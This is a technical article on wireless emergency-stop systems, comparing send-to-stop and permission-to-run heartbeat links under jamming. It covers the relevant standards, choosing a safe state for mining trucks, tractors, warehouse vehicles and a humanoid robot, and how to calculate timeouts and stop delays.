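# Jamming wireless emergency stops: heartbeat links that halt the machine when the signal is lost

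## How a wireless emergency stop works

An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine to prevent or reduce harm, usually by pressing a red button on a yellow background. A wireless emergency stop replaces the button's wire with a radio link, so a worker can hold the button or wear it on a belt. Manufacturers sell these systems for conveyors, cranes, construction machines and mines. Cattron, one such manufacturer, presents them in its guide *Wireless Emergency Stop Systems* as an addition to the machine's wired buttons. Stagg (2022) notes in *Wireless Emergency Stop Systems and Corresponding Methods of Operating a Wireless Emergency*, a patent that Cattron holds, that the nearest fixed button may be inside the danger zone.

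The radio link is the weak point of a wireless emergency stop. Jamming, a deliberate radio transmission that prevents a receiver from decoding the wanted signal, can keep the button's signal from reaching the machine. Depending on the link's design, jamming either leaves the worker unprotected or stops the machine.

### One conveyor, two links

Suppose a worker beside a parcel conveyor has a wireless stop button clipped to their belt, and someone outside the fence switches on a jammer. A minute later, a colleague's sleeve catches in a roller, and the worker presses the button.

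With a send-to-stop link, the machine runs until a stop message arrives. If a jammer blocks that message, a conveyor keeps running even though a worker has pressed the button. Nobody is warned that the link is jammed, because the receiver normally gets no messages and cannot tell whether the button hasn't been pressed or its message has been blocked.

On a permission-to-run link, the button continuously sends heartbeats, which are messages at regular intervals, and the conveyor runs only while valid ones arrive. The jammer blocks these too. When the gap since the last valid heartbeat exceeds the timeout, the longest gap the receiver accepts, the receiver stops the conveyor. By the time the sleeve reaches the roller, the conveyor has been stopped for most of a minute.

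| Radio signal | Button | Send-to-stop link | Permission-to-run link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Not pressed | Machine runs | Machine runs |
| Present | Pressed | Machine stops when the stop message arrives | Machine stops when the stop message arrives, or at the timeout if the button simply goes silent |
| Absent | Not pressed | Machine runs, with no working wireless stop | Machine stops at the timeout |
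| Absent | Pressed | Machine keeps running | Machine has already stopped, or stops at the timeout |

The designs behave differently only when the signal is lost. A send-to-stop link then gives no protection, and the operator finds out only when pressing the button fails to stop the machine. A permission-to-run link stops the machine when the signal is lost, so a jammer or ordinary interference from other radio equipment can halt a conveyor that was endangering nobody. Engineers call this a false stop or a nuisance trip.

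A worker who presses the stop button just after jamming begins has to wait for the rest of the timeout before the machine starts to stop. The main standard for these links is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2017), better known as IEC 62745. It recommends a timeout of no more than half a second, with the exact figure based on a risk assessment. In that time, a belt moving at one metre per second travels up to half a metre before it starts to stop.

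### From the button to the brake

The portable unit holds the button, a battery and a radio. IEC 62745 calls the portable unit the "remote station" and the receiver the "base station", since both ends transmit on two-way systems. A typical message carries the operator's commands, an error-detection code, and an address code that ties it to one receiver. The receiver treats a message as valid only if the address matches and the error check passes. A heartbeat can be a "neutral" message, which keeps the link alive without setting any hazardous part of the machine in motion.

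The error check matters because noise mistaken for a heartbeat would keep the machine running without permission, whereas a lost heartbeat at worst interrupts production. One of the two tests the IEC accepts is that a corrupted message gets through less than once in 100 million times, assuming that one bit in every thousand arrives wrong.

An installer wires the receiver into the machine's stop circuit, the loop through which current must flow before the machine may run. Wired emergency buttons usually sit in the same loop, and opening it at any point stops the machine. The receiver opens it with safety relays, which are electrically operated switches. Stagg describes two such relays in series with the existing wired circuit, and allows for separate relays for a pressed button and for lost communication. They open on any of four events:

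- a fault inside the receiver;
- a pressed button on a linked portable unit;
- lost communication with a linked unit;
- a fault in a linked unit.

The relays control the brakes and the contactor or electronic drive that feeds the motor. A level conveyor may need little more than friction to stop. On an inclined belt or a hoist, the load would run back once the motor stopped driving it, so designers commonly fit a spring-applied brake that electric current holds open. Cutting the current then removes power from the motor and applies the brake at the same time.

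The relays work on the same principle. Current in the relay's coil holds the contacts closed against a spring, and when the current fails the spring opens them. With this usual arrangement, a blown fuse, a broken wire or a dead power supply stops the conveyor. If the receiver instead had to energise a relay to stop the machine, any of those faults would leave the conveyor running with no means of stopping it, and the fault could stay hidden until somebody needed the button. A relay contact can still weld shut, so there are two in series, either of which can break the circuit alone.

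A permission-to-run link applies this logic to radio. The machine runs only while it receives the heartbeat, just as a wired machine runs only while current flows through its stop circuit. Stagg argues that the machine should stop when communication is lost because an operator might press the button while the portable unit can't transmit.

In the patent's design, the relays stay closed and the machine runs when no portable unit has linked to the receiver. The heartbeat rule therefore doesn't protect a worker whose unit never links, and that worker has no wireless stop. The receiver can optionally keep the machine from running until a minimum number of units have linked.

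### Stop categories

Opening the stop circuit need not cut the motor's power at that instant. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, numbered IEC 60204-1 and amended in 2021, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* give much the same definitions:

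- **Category 0:** the system cuts power to the actuators (motors, cylinders and the like) at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes catch it.
- **Category 1:** the drive keeps its power while it slows the machine under control, and loses it once the machine is at a standstill.
- **Category 2:** the drive slows the machine under control and keeps its power afterwards.

Only categories 0 and 1 may serve as an emergency stop. Under the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), the choice between them depends on the risk assessment. Category 2 does not qualify because the machine stays still only while a powered drive holds it in place. On Universal Robots' arms, the red button triggers a category 1 stop, while a light curtain or scanner typically triggers a category 2 "safeguard stop", from which the robot can resume quickly.

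The United States was slower to accept category 1. According to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*, the American standard NFPA 79 restricted emergency stops to category 0 until its 2002 revision. The usual argument for category 1 is that a powered drive can stop a heavy machine sooner than friction can, but the drive has to work properly during the emergency.

### The operator's stop and the automatic stop

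IEC 62745 distinguishes four stop functions. A control stop is an ordinary stop, such as letting go of a hold-to-run button. A general safe stop is a safety function that the operator triggers from the portable unit, and it only has to work while the wireless system has control of the machine. An emergency stop has to work at all times, and it needs a red-on-yellow button that latches mechanically. IEC (2026), the latest edition of the standard for the button itself, excludes devices without a latch.

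The automatic stop happens without an operator's action. IEC requires it when the system detects a fault in one of its safety-related parts, when transmission ceases, and when no valid signal has arrived within the timeout. A jammer triggers the last of these, called the loss-of-signal stop. On the conveyor, an automatic stop looks the same as an emergency stop because both switch off all the receiver's safety outputs, but an emergency stop means that somebody saw a danger, while an automatic stop means that the link or the equipment failed.

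IEC requires an automatic stop in every system under the standard, and with good reason. ISO requires an emergency stop to be available at all times, which no radio link can guarantee. The automatic stop makes up for most of this shortfall by halting the machine soon after the button can no longer reach it. It therefore has to be at least as dependable as the button it stands in for, and IEC sets its required integrity no lower than that of any other safety-related stop in the system. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop, wired or wireless, complements guards and other safeguards and may not replace them.

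IEC 62745 also distinguishes active from passive stops, independently of the first pair of terms. A stop is active if a stop message triggers it and passive if the absence of a valid signal does. In some systems, pressing the stop button only makes the transmitter stop transmitting, so a deliberate press produces a passive stop. This lengthens the stop delay, the time from the press to the start of the stop, because the receiver must first wait for the timeout to expire. If the transmitter sends a stop message before it stops transmitting, the stop begins sooner on a clear channel, and the loss of signal still stops the machine on a jammed one.

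When several workers share one machine, Stagg lets a worker leave the link by holding down a separate button for about three seconds, and the machine keeps running. Under IEC 62745, if several units with emergency stops are communicating with one receiver, disabling any of them must trigger an automatic stop. If unlinking counts as disabling, Stagg's design is hard to reconcile with the standard, and an assessor would want that question settled before approving it.

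IEC is now revising the standard. It circulated the committee draft of a second edition, *Safety of machinery* (2025), on 28 November 2025, and voting closed on 20 February 2026. According to the European catalogue entry, the results have gone to the committee and publication is forecast for 20 June 2027. Until then the 2017 edition stands, and the draft carries a warning that it should not be used for reference. The draft keeps the automatic stop mandatory, and a note restates the rule from IEC 60204-1 that a wireless button may not be the only means of triggering a machine's emergency stop. The main additions relevant to jamming are a clause on cybersecurity and tables that grade protection against jamming and against the recording and replaying of messages. The draft treats jamming as an attack, whereas the 2017 edition mentions electromagnetic interference, alongside a flat battery, as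 a possible cause of a passive stop.

### Safety and availability

Two scales grade how unlikely a stop function is to fail dangerously, and so how far a designer may rely on it. Safety integrity level (SIL), from the standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061, uses numbers, with a higher number meaning a dangerous failure is less likely. Performance level (PL), from ISO 13849, uses a different method and letters from a to e.

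IEC requires a wireless stop to meet at least SIL 1 or PL c, and no single fault may disable a safety-related stop. Cattron lists products rated from PL c up to SIL 3. These ratings cover failures to stop when a stop is needed. A link that halted a conveyor every ten minutes for no reason could still be rated SIL 3, because a false stop does not count as a dangerous failure. Buyers need other figures to tell how often the machine will stand idle.

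Jamming a send-to-stop link is an attack on safety, because someone could be hurt if the button fails, and the victim may not know about the jamming until then. Jamming a permission-to-run link is usually an attack on availability, the share of the time the machine can run when its owner wants it to. The owner loses output but notices the problem at once. This is a good trade for most machines, but it assumes that standing still is harmless, which is not always true. According to a note in IEC's *BS EN 60204-1:2018* (2018), the British printing of IEC 60204-1, a machine that loses its wireless control may first have to reach a predetermined state so that the automatic stop does not create a hazard of its own.

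## Deciding whether a machine is safe when it stops

A permission-to-run link can stop the machine at any moment, so the designer has to establish beforehand that stopping is safe in every situation where the signal might fail. ISO 17757, the standard for driverless mining machines, distinguishes a "halted state" from a "safe state". In its first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), a machine is in a halted state when all motion has ceased and an operator must act before it can resume. It is in a safe state, whether running or shut down, when a risk assessment finds the risk of a hazardous event acceptable. A truck halted across a busy junction may not be in a safe state.

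An emergency stop would not reduce the risk on some machines, and ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, excludes them (ISO, 2015).

### A procedure for choosing the safe state

1. List the machine's operating situations, including rare ones. NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline from the mine-safety regulator of New South Wales, is a useful source of prompts: pedestrians, authorised or not; people in other vehicles; people on structures such as conveyors; inspections, repairs and changes in the weather.
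2. For each situation, work out what a sudden stop does to people, to the load and to nearby machines. Do this for the seconds in which the machine slows down, and again for the hours it may then stand there, because a jammer can stay on all day.
3. Repeat the exercise with every machine in radio range stopping at once. A mechanical fault usually stops one machine, but a jammer can stop a fleet.
4. Choose an immediate stop if cutting the power does no harm, as on a level conveyor. Choose a controlled stop if the machine needs power to steer, balance or hold its load while it slows. If standstill is itself dangerous, choose another safe state.
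5. Write down what the choice depends on, such as a brake, a sensor or a battery, and check that it works without the radio.

For a driverless haul truck, part of the result might look like this:

| Situation | People | Load | Nearby machines | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level road | Little effect | Stays in the tray | Vehicles behind need room to brake | Controlled stop |
| Wet descent, fully loaded | A skid could reach a vehicle ahead | Makes the brakes work harder | A crewed vehicle behind may brake too late | Controlled stop with steering, then parking brake |
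| Middle of a junction | Crews may be unable to leave the area | Little effect | Crossing traffic has to stop | Controlled stop beyond the junction, if onboard sensors can cover the extra distance |
| Parked, with a fitter aboard | Safe only while the truck stays still | Little effect | Another truck could hit it | Stay halted, with the drive isolated |

The importance of the radio link depends on what else protects people. In *An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines*, Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen (2020) found three approaches in the standards. In the first, the machine carries its own sensors and safety system, which they considered workable only indoors. The second, for busy outdoor sites, separates machines from people and controls who enters. In the third, for quiet places, an operator monitors the machine and takes over when something goes wrong, provided there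 is time. These approaches roughly match warehouses, mines and farms, and losing the signal has different consequences in each.

### Haul trucks in mines

Driverless haul trucks work in an "autonomous operating zone", an area the mine sets aside for them. The NSW Resources Regulator says people still enter the zone for reasons including inspections, repairs and road maintenance, and warns that an unintended encounter with a machine could be fatal.

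The current edition of the standard is *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024. The 2017 edition already required that a person be able to stop every driverless machine from a safe distance, and that each machine be able to stop itself using onboard equipment. Each machine's control system had to keep it safe while braking, including in adverse conditions. ISO also recommended that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay before the brakes act, which an assessor needs to calculate stopping distance.

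Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum issued a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), which WorkSafe WA still publishes. The code recommends that a driverless operation be at least as safe as a crewed one, even when it loses communications, and that the system shut down to a safe condition when parts of it fail. Its reporting rules put safety before availability by requiring a mine to report a truck that fails to stop on command but not one that fails to start.

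Caterpillar's Command for hauling is one of the systems in use. Its trucks have several ways to stop, and they depend on different links.

**The site network** connects each truck to the control system. Cisco, which sells such networks, says the emergency stop on a driverless mine vehicle usually engages and shuts the vehicle down if the link between its onboard controls and the site's safety system breaks. If one vehicle's position is lost, every vehicle in the zone may have to stop. A lost link can also mean that people have to enter the zone to recover the trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two operators whose stopped trucks drove forward as they tried to board.

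The A-Stop, a handheld stop, works separately from that network. According to Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line*, everyone who enters the zone carries one. Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012), an instruction manual, gives its range as about 300 metres and its frequency as 919 MHz. Pressing the button starts a controlled stop on every truck in range, and none resumes its task automatically.

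The manual also describes a heartbeat between the truck and the two receivers mounted on it. The handset, however, transmits a stop signal only after somebody presses the button, so the link from handset to truck is send-to-stop. The onboard heartbeat can show that a receiver is working, but not that the handset can reach it. A worker can check the radio path by holding down a test button, and trucks that receive the test message sound their horns. If someone jammed 919 MHz after that check but didn't disrupt the site network, the trucks would keep running and the handset would be unable to stop them.

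**Onboard sensors** can detect an obstacle without either radio link. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* describes a perception system that slows or stops the truck when it detects an obstacle. That is the manufacturer's own account, and no mine should rely on sensors alone. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls against collisions: proximity detection and collision avoidance, separation of people from vehicles, mine road design, fit-for-purpose autonomous systems, and effective isolation of the machines' energy.

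### The collision at Christmas Creek

In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia ran into a parked one at low speed, injuring nobody. *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, an article in the mine-safety journal AMSJ, drew on a newspaper account that the moving truck was reversing and its back corner smashed into the parked truck's cab.

Press reports linked the collision to a dropout in the Wi-Fi between the truck and the control centre, but the evidence is thin. Both AMSJ and *Not so autonomous*, a report on Mining.com, say only that this "is believed", without saying by whom. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the autonomous system had failed, but AMSJ reports that the company was investigating why its wireless network had broken down. Both statements can be true if Fortescue regarded the network as separate from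 the autonomous system, though a truck that needs the network for permission to move can hardly be assessed without considering the network.

Fortescue expected to finish its investigation soon, according to *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. The state's mines department planned to review the company's report before deciding whether to act. Neither appears to have published findings, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

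A Wi-Fi dropout does not explain the collision by itself, because a truck that loses its link should stop. CIO's *Fortescue driverless truck involved in low speed crash* (2019) shows that Fortescue was fitting Caterpillar's technology to trucks at the mining hub that includes Christmas Creek. An anonymous reader of AMSJ argued that Caterpillar's system halts any truck after a set time without a connection, so the moving truck must have had one. The reader thought its perception system or a mistake in procedure was a more likely cause. That is plausible, but the reader overlooked the delay before the system halts a truck, during which the truck can keep reversing. It is also possible that the parked truck had lost its connection and the control system no longer had its correct position.

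Whatever the cause, the truck that was hit was standing still. Stopping a machine protects people from that machine, but not from others that are still moving. Anyone sitting in the parked truck's cab, as a recovery crew might, would have been at the point of impact.

### Driverless tractors and their implements

The implement behind a tractor needs its own safe state, even in an empty field where the tractor moves slowly, the ground is often fairly level and there is little traffic. After the tractor halts, a mower is still dangerous if its blades keep turning, and a sprayer that keeps spraying soaks one patch of crop. The 2018 edition of ISO 18497, the standard for highly automated farm machines, covered tool movements as well as machine movements. Tiusanen and colleagues reviewed that edition, but ISO replaced it with a four-part series in 2024, so an assessor should work from the newer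 text.

The 2018 edition required the machine to stop, or to transfer control to the operator, when it detected an error in its perception system. Under ISO 10975, the standard for self-steering tractors with a driver aboard, a fault ends automatic operation and returns control to the driver, with audible and visible warnings. The operator of a driverless tractor, however, may be at the farmhouse. If the mobile signal is lost, neither the warning nor the operator's reply can get through, so the tractor must be able to reach its safe state alone.

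John Deere's driverless 8R, announced in January 2022, is a tractor of this kind. It detects obstacles with stereo cameras, and the farmer supervises it from a phone.

Weak rural coverage makes a simple "stop when the link is lost" rule disruptive. Suppose a field has a patch 60 metres square without mobile coverage. A tractor pulling a 12-metre implement crosses the patch five times, and at 2.5 metres per second each crossing takes 24 seconds. With a half-second timeout, the tractor would stop inside the patch on all five passes, and each time the farmer would have to drive out to it because it cannot be restarted remotely there. A 30-second timeout would let it cross, but it could travel 75 metres without supervision.

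Whether those 75 metres are acceptable depends on what the link is for. If it only lets a distant farmer watch the tractor's progress, the tractor could finish the row, relying on its own sensors for protection, and then wait. A worker on foot who relies on a stop button needs a much shorter timeout and a local radio link between the button and the tractor that works without the mobile network. If one mobile connection did both jobs, the designer would have to choose between constant false stops and a stop button that might not work for half a minute.

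Letting the tractor continue also makes safety depend heavily on its sensors. Tiusanen and colleagues point out that a failed sensor does not detect a person, and that outdoor sensors often get worse gradually as conditions deteriorate, with no clear limit at which they stop being reliable. They found no standard definition of the outdoor conditions in which a sensor must work. A requirement to operate in fog, for example, is of little use unless it specifies the fog's density and droplet size. A cautious design would slow the tractor when its link fails and stop it at once if its view also becomes poor.

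### Automated guided vehicles in warehouses

An automated guided vehicle, or AGV, carries goods through a building without a driver. The relevant standard is ISO 3691-4, whose 2020 edition Tiusanen and colleagues reviewed and which ISO updated in 2023. The 2020 edition tied speed to the protection available:

- In an **operating hazard zone**, where a person could be exposed to a hazard, the limit was 0.3 metres per second without person detection rated PL d. With it, the limit was between 0.7 and 1.2, depending on clearance and conditions. The vehicle also had to give extra audible or visible warnings.
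- In a **restricted zone**, open only to authorised people, the limit was 0.3 metres per second without person detection in the direction of travel and 1.2 with it.
- In a **confined zone**, an enclosed space, authorised people could enter only after the vehicles had stopped.

During a half-second timeout, a vehicle travels 60 centimetres at 1.2 metres per second and 15 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second. Stopping is usually safe here largely because these speeds are low. The main exception is a vehicle with a raised load, since hard braking can tip it or throw a pallet off the forks. The standard treats the control of speed, steering and load handling for stability as a separate safety function.

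It also required PL d for the stop triggered by person detection, but only PL c for the emergency stop. The vehicle's main protection is therefore on board and should keep working if the radio fails. The MiR250, a warehouse robot from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots, has safety laser scanners at two opposite corners for this purpose.

An AGV that loses contact with its fleet controller can thus finish the route segment already assigned to it and wait at the end with its scanners active. Tiusanen and colleagues list examples of safety functions from the standard, and none is a stop on lost communication. But if workers also have a wireless emergency stop, IEC 62745 applies to that link, and the vehicle must stop when the timeout expires. A site with both links should therefore keep them separate, so that a brief loss of the fleet controller's Wi-Fi doesn't halt every vehicle in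 the building.

### Ramps, suspended loads and escape routes

The same stop can be safe for a haul truck on level ground and dangerous on a ramp. On level ground, a truck moving at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a deceleration of 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres. On a 10 per cent descent, gravity cancels about half of that braking, and the distance doubles to about 50 metres. Braking harder helps only while the tyres grip. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum lists sliding and skidding among the risks for driverless equipment, along with vehicles leaving their path and falling to a lower level.

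The sensible choice on a ramp is a controlled stop that preserves steering, followed by a parking brake that holds without power. The stop can also endanger vehicles behind. Other driverless trucks on the same network may brake at the same moment, but the driver of a crewed vehicle gets no such signal. *The rise of private wireless explained*, an article sponsored by Nokia, which sells these networks, mentions the sudden stop of a 400-ton machine as a safety issue in itself. The physics supports that claim despite Nokia's commercial interest.

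A suspended load keeps moving after the crane stops. If a crane trolley stops instantly from speed *v*, a load on a rope of length *L* swings about *v*√(*L*/*g*) beyond it, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a trolley speed of one metre per second and a ten-metre rope, the load swings roughly one metre. Slowing the trolley evenly over one full swing of the load, about 6.3 seconds, leaves almost no swing at the end, but the trolley travels another 3.2 metres. The better choice depends on whether people are nearer to the side of the load or to the path ahead.

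A machine that stops while carrying a load must also keep holding it. A spring-applied hoist brake does this without power, but an electromagnet drops its load as soon as its current fails, and a vacuum gripper may let go soon after losing power. For magnets and vacuum grippers, the emergency stop should halt the motion but leave the gripping power on, with a battery or vacuum reserve in case the main supply fails too. The load cannot hang indefinitely, so the designer also needs to provide a way to lower it by hand while the radio is still jammed.

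A vehicle can stop correctly and still create a danger by blocking an escape route. If an AGV halts in a fire-exit aisle, or a loader halts in a mine's only exit tunnel, nobody can move it remotely while the link is down. Road vehicles constantly risk blocking the way when they stop. Tiusanen and colleagues note that a driverless road vehicle should stay controllable for as long as possible so that it can leave the traffic and reach the side of the road, whereas a machine on a work site can usually just stop.

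To keep a machine from blocking an escape route, the route can be marked as a place where the machine may not stop after losing its signal. The machine would instead use its own sensors to move slowly to the nearest clear spot. A worker's wireless stop button would not work during that move, so this is acceptable only where onboard person detection is good enough to replace it. It is safer to route machines away from escape routes altogether, or to fit small vehicles with a mechanical release so that people can push them aside. Neither option works for a loader in a narrow tunnel, so the mine would need a second way out.

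### A humanoid robot that falls when the power is cut

Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but it makes a walking robot collapse. Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026). Conventional safety standards assume that a machine without energy is safe. A humanoid's safe state is standing still and balanced, and staying that way requires power, working sensors and functioning software.

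The engineers tested the idea on a Unitree G1, a humanoid that moved small cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing a row of beams, guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency-stop button were connected to a safety-rated controller, which communicated with the robot by radio. If valid messages stopped arriving, a watchdog timer expired and the robot went into a balanced stand, which is an unusual safe state for a permission-to-run link.

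Ding and colleagues broke the link in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired uplink and stopping the controller. They tried each method three times, and in all 12 trials the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the trials were independent, the true fall rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. All four methods also cut communication completely, so the trials did not test a jammer that lets some messages through. They left the effect of lost packets and the rate of false stops to a later study.

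A stop that is too abrupt can knock the robot over. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish its step before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. The stopping time affects how far away people must be. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, sets the minimum distance as *S* = *KT* + *C*, where *K* is a person's approach speed, *T* is the total stopping time and *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the study's worst-case stopping time of 1.1 seconds gives 1.76 metres before adding *C*.

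That figure looks too low for a jammed link. The study's worst-case times add up to 1.1 seconds, but that includes only 39 milliseconds for normal wireless transmission. If the link fails just as someone crosses the light curtain, the robot may not react until the watchdog expires, up to 192 milliseconds later. The total is then almost 1.3 seconds, which matches the slowest trial and raises the distance to about 2.1 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which increases the distance further.

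Certification is also an obstacle. The study used a conventional Siemens system for comparison, in which two monitored switches cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid has no equivalent. Its balance depends on proprietary software, and the computer that receives the stop command is not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the complete robot meets PL e or SIL 3.

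They tentatively suggest that the robot's balanced halt resembles a category 1 stop. But the robot keeps its power on to stay upright, which better fits the definition of category 2, and a category 2 stop cannot serve as an emergency stop. Cutting the power once the robot is standing still would make it fall, unless it first sat down or a support took its weight. For now, they recommend limiting the robot to walking speeds from which its balance controller can recover, and providing physical protection against a fall in case that controller fails.

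## Designing the heartbeat and setting its timeout

Once the designer has chosen a safe state, the receiver has to put the machine into it soon after the link fails, but not every time a message goes missing. How well it does this depends on what each message contains and how long the receiver waits for the next one.

### One heartbeat from button to relay

Suppose the conveyor worker's belt unit sends ten heartbeats a second. Each one goes through the same steps:

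1. The unit reads the stop button. The unit in Cattron's *Safe E Stop User Manual* has two contacts, so one stuck contact need not hide a press.
2. It adds its own address and the next number from a counter.
3. It calculates an error-detecting code from the message and, in newer designs, an authentication tag that also depends on a secret key.
4. It transmits the message.
5. The receiver recalculates the code and the tag, and checks the address and the counter.
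6. If everything matches and the button is not pressed, the receiver restarts its timer. If the button is pressed, it opens the relays at once.
7. If the timer reaches the timeout, the receiver opens the relays anyway.

Each field catches a different fault:

| Field | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Button state | A press | A press that the contacts fail to register |
| Device address | A heartbeat from another machine's button | Faults in messages from the right button |
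| Counter | Repeated, reordered or inserted messages | Messages that arrive in order but late |
| Error-detecting code | Bits that noise has changed | A forged message with a correctly calculated code |
| Authentication tag | Messages from anyone without the key | A recorded message, unless the tag also covers a counter that has moved on |

A message that fails any check does not reset the timer, but one bad message doesn't have to stop the machine. *Jiao* (2026) describes a safety layer for messages inside a robot's computer. The layer drops a corrupted message and retries, and it triggers a safe stop only if the corruption persists.

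Delay is the hardest fault to detect. Suppose a congested access point delivers one heartbeat ten milliseconds late, the next twenty, the next thirty, and so on. The counter stays in order and no gap between heartbeats reaches the timeout, but after a few minutes a press of the stop button could take seconds to arrive. The OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of an industrial communication standard, lists only one measure against unacceptable delay, a timeout with a receipt. The receiver sends a request and accepts only an answer that comes back in time. Cattron's receiver also polls each portable unit and waits for its reply.

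### How strong the checks need to be

Cattron's messages carry an 8-bit message type, one of 32,768 system addresses, a frame counter and a 16-bit error-detecting code. Random bits would match the type, address and code about once in 550 billion attempts. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) gives a formula that multiplies such odds by the rate at which stray messages arrive, by default one per thousand hours for each device. For Cattron's fields, even without the frame counter, the result is about 2 in 10¹⁵ per hour, which is negligible beside the one in ten million per hour that SIL 3 allows.

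The result depends heavily on that default. If noise produced ten random messages a second, the figure would rise to about 6.5 in 100 million per hour, more than half of the SIL 3 allowance. A related problem is that engineers usually assume each bit flips independently with the same small probability. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) argues that this model may not describe several kinds of error well, particularly when encryption runs underneath the safety checks, and that a durable protocol should withstand the worst case, in which half the bits are wrong and the message is effectively random.

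A single false heartbeat keeps the machine running for at most one more timeout period, so noise would have to pass the receiver's checks repeatedly to prevent the stop.

An error-detecting code does not prevent forgery, because anyone who knows the format can calculate the code. Cattron's manual lists no authentication tag among its security features and says the frame counter prevents "data frame hacking". The counter does let the receiver detect a simple replay, but the manual's claim is too strong, because an attacker who has heard one message can work out the next number.

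The prototype in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) uses IO-Link Wireless, a radio standard for factory sensors. Each safety message carries a slot number that identifies the device, a 5-bit counter, a 4-byte error-detecting code and a 4-byte tag. The portable unit returns the slot number and counter with their bits inverted, presumably so that the receiver cannot accept an echo of its own message as a reply. A 5-bit counter repeats every 32 messages, so a designer who uses one has to make sure that no message can arrive 32 messages late.

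The tag adds little delay, but it makes each message longer. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured an average radio delay of 1.50 milliseconds without the tag and 1.86 with it. The longer messages cut the number of safety devices that could share one track, or transmission schedule, from four to two. On a busy site, that may mean buying more receivers or sending heartbeats less often.

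### Where the timer must sit

A timer is useful only if it can stop the machine without using the failed link. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) learned this while driving two motorised rubbish bins around plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn, as they report in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*. Hidden operators steered the bins over Wi-Fi and had to hold down a button to keep them moving. Releasing it was supposed to stop the motors.

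In early tests, a robot could leave Wi-Fi range just before the stop command reached it. The motor controller, a separate board below the robot's main computer, then kept executing the last command it had received, so the robot continued driving after the operator had let go of the button.

Bu and colleagues fixed this with a watchdog timer on the motor controller. The operator's software sends commands continuously, even when the commanded speed is zero. If none arrives for one second, the controller shuts the motors down, whatever the last command was.

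The timer therefore belongs in the last component that could keep the machine moving by itself. On the conveyor, that is the receiver that holds the relays closed. A timer on the operator's side can sound an alarm when the link fails, but it can't stop the machine. A timer on the robot's main computer is better, but it fails if that computer freezes while the motor controller keeps running.

Even a well-placed timer fails if something upstream keeps sending it old messages. Suppose the robot's main computer repeats the latest speed command ten times a second to keep the motion smooth. The motor board then keeps receiving commands that look new long after the radio signal is lost. The computer must either forward only newly received commands or forward the original counter for the motor board to check. Queues cause a milder version of the same fault. If ten stored commands are released at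 ten a second, the machine keeps running for another second. Bu and colleagues suggest choosing the queue size carefully and discarding old commands where the application allows.

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracked rescue robot with the cut-off close to its motors. The wireless receiver holds one input on a control board high, and the board cuts motor power when that input drops. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested cannot use this design because it would fall if its power were cut. Its timer runs in software on its ordinary computer and sends a halt command to the balance controller, so the stop depends on both the computer and the controller.

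### Working out the stop delay

The worst moment to press the button is just after the unit has sent its last successful heartbeat. That message still reports "not pressed", and it restarts the timer when it arrives. The stop delay is then

*D* = *d* + *W* + *c* + *r*

where *d* is the longest time a heartbeat can take to arrive, *W* is the timeout, *c* is the receiver's processing time and *r* is the time the relays take to open. If the receiver is to stop after *n* missed heartbeats sent at intervals of *h*, the timeout is

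*W* = *nh* + *m*

where *m* is a small margin for messages that arrive slightly late. Without the margin, a heartbeat that was only a millisecond late could count as missing.

Suppose the conveyor's unit sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, and the receiver stops the conveyor after three missed heartbeats plus a margin of 50 milliseconds, giving a timeout of 350 milliseconds. Transmission adds 20 milliseconds, processing 10 and the relays 20, so the worst-case stop delay is 400 milliseconds. On a clear link, the delay is only 50 milliseconds if the unit sends its stop message immediately, or up to 150 if it waits for the next scheduled heartbeat.

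The machine keeps moving at full speed during the stop delay and then has to brake. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, it travels

*vD* + *v*²/2*a*

before it comes to rest. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 m/s² covers 0.8 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking, 1.8 metres in all. A truck at 60 km/h with the same deceleration covers 6.7 metres and then 69, about 76 in all. Shortening the timeout matters most for slow machines that work close to people, where the delay makes up a large share of the stopping distance. For the truck, speed and brakes matter far more.

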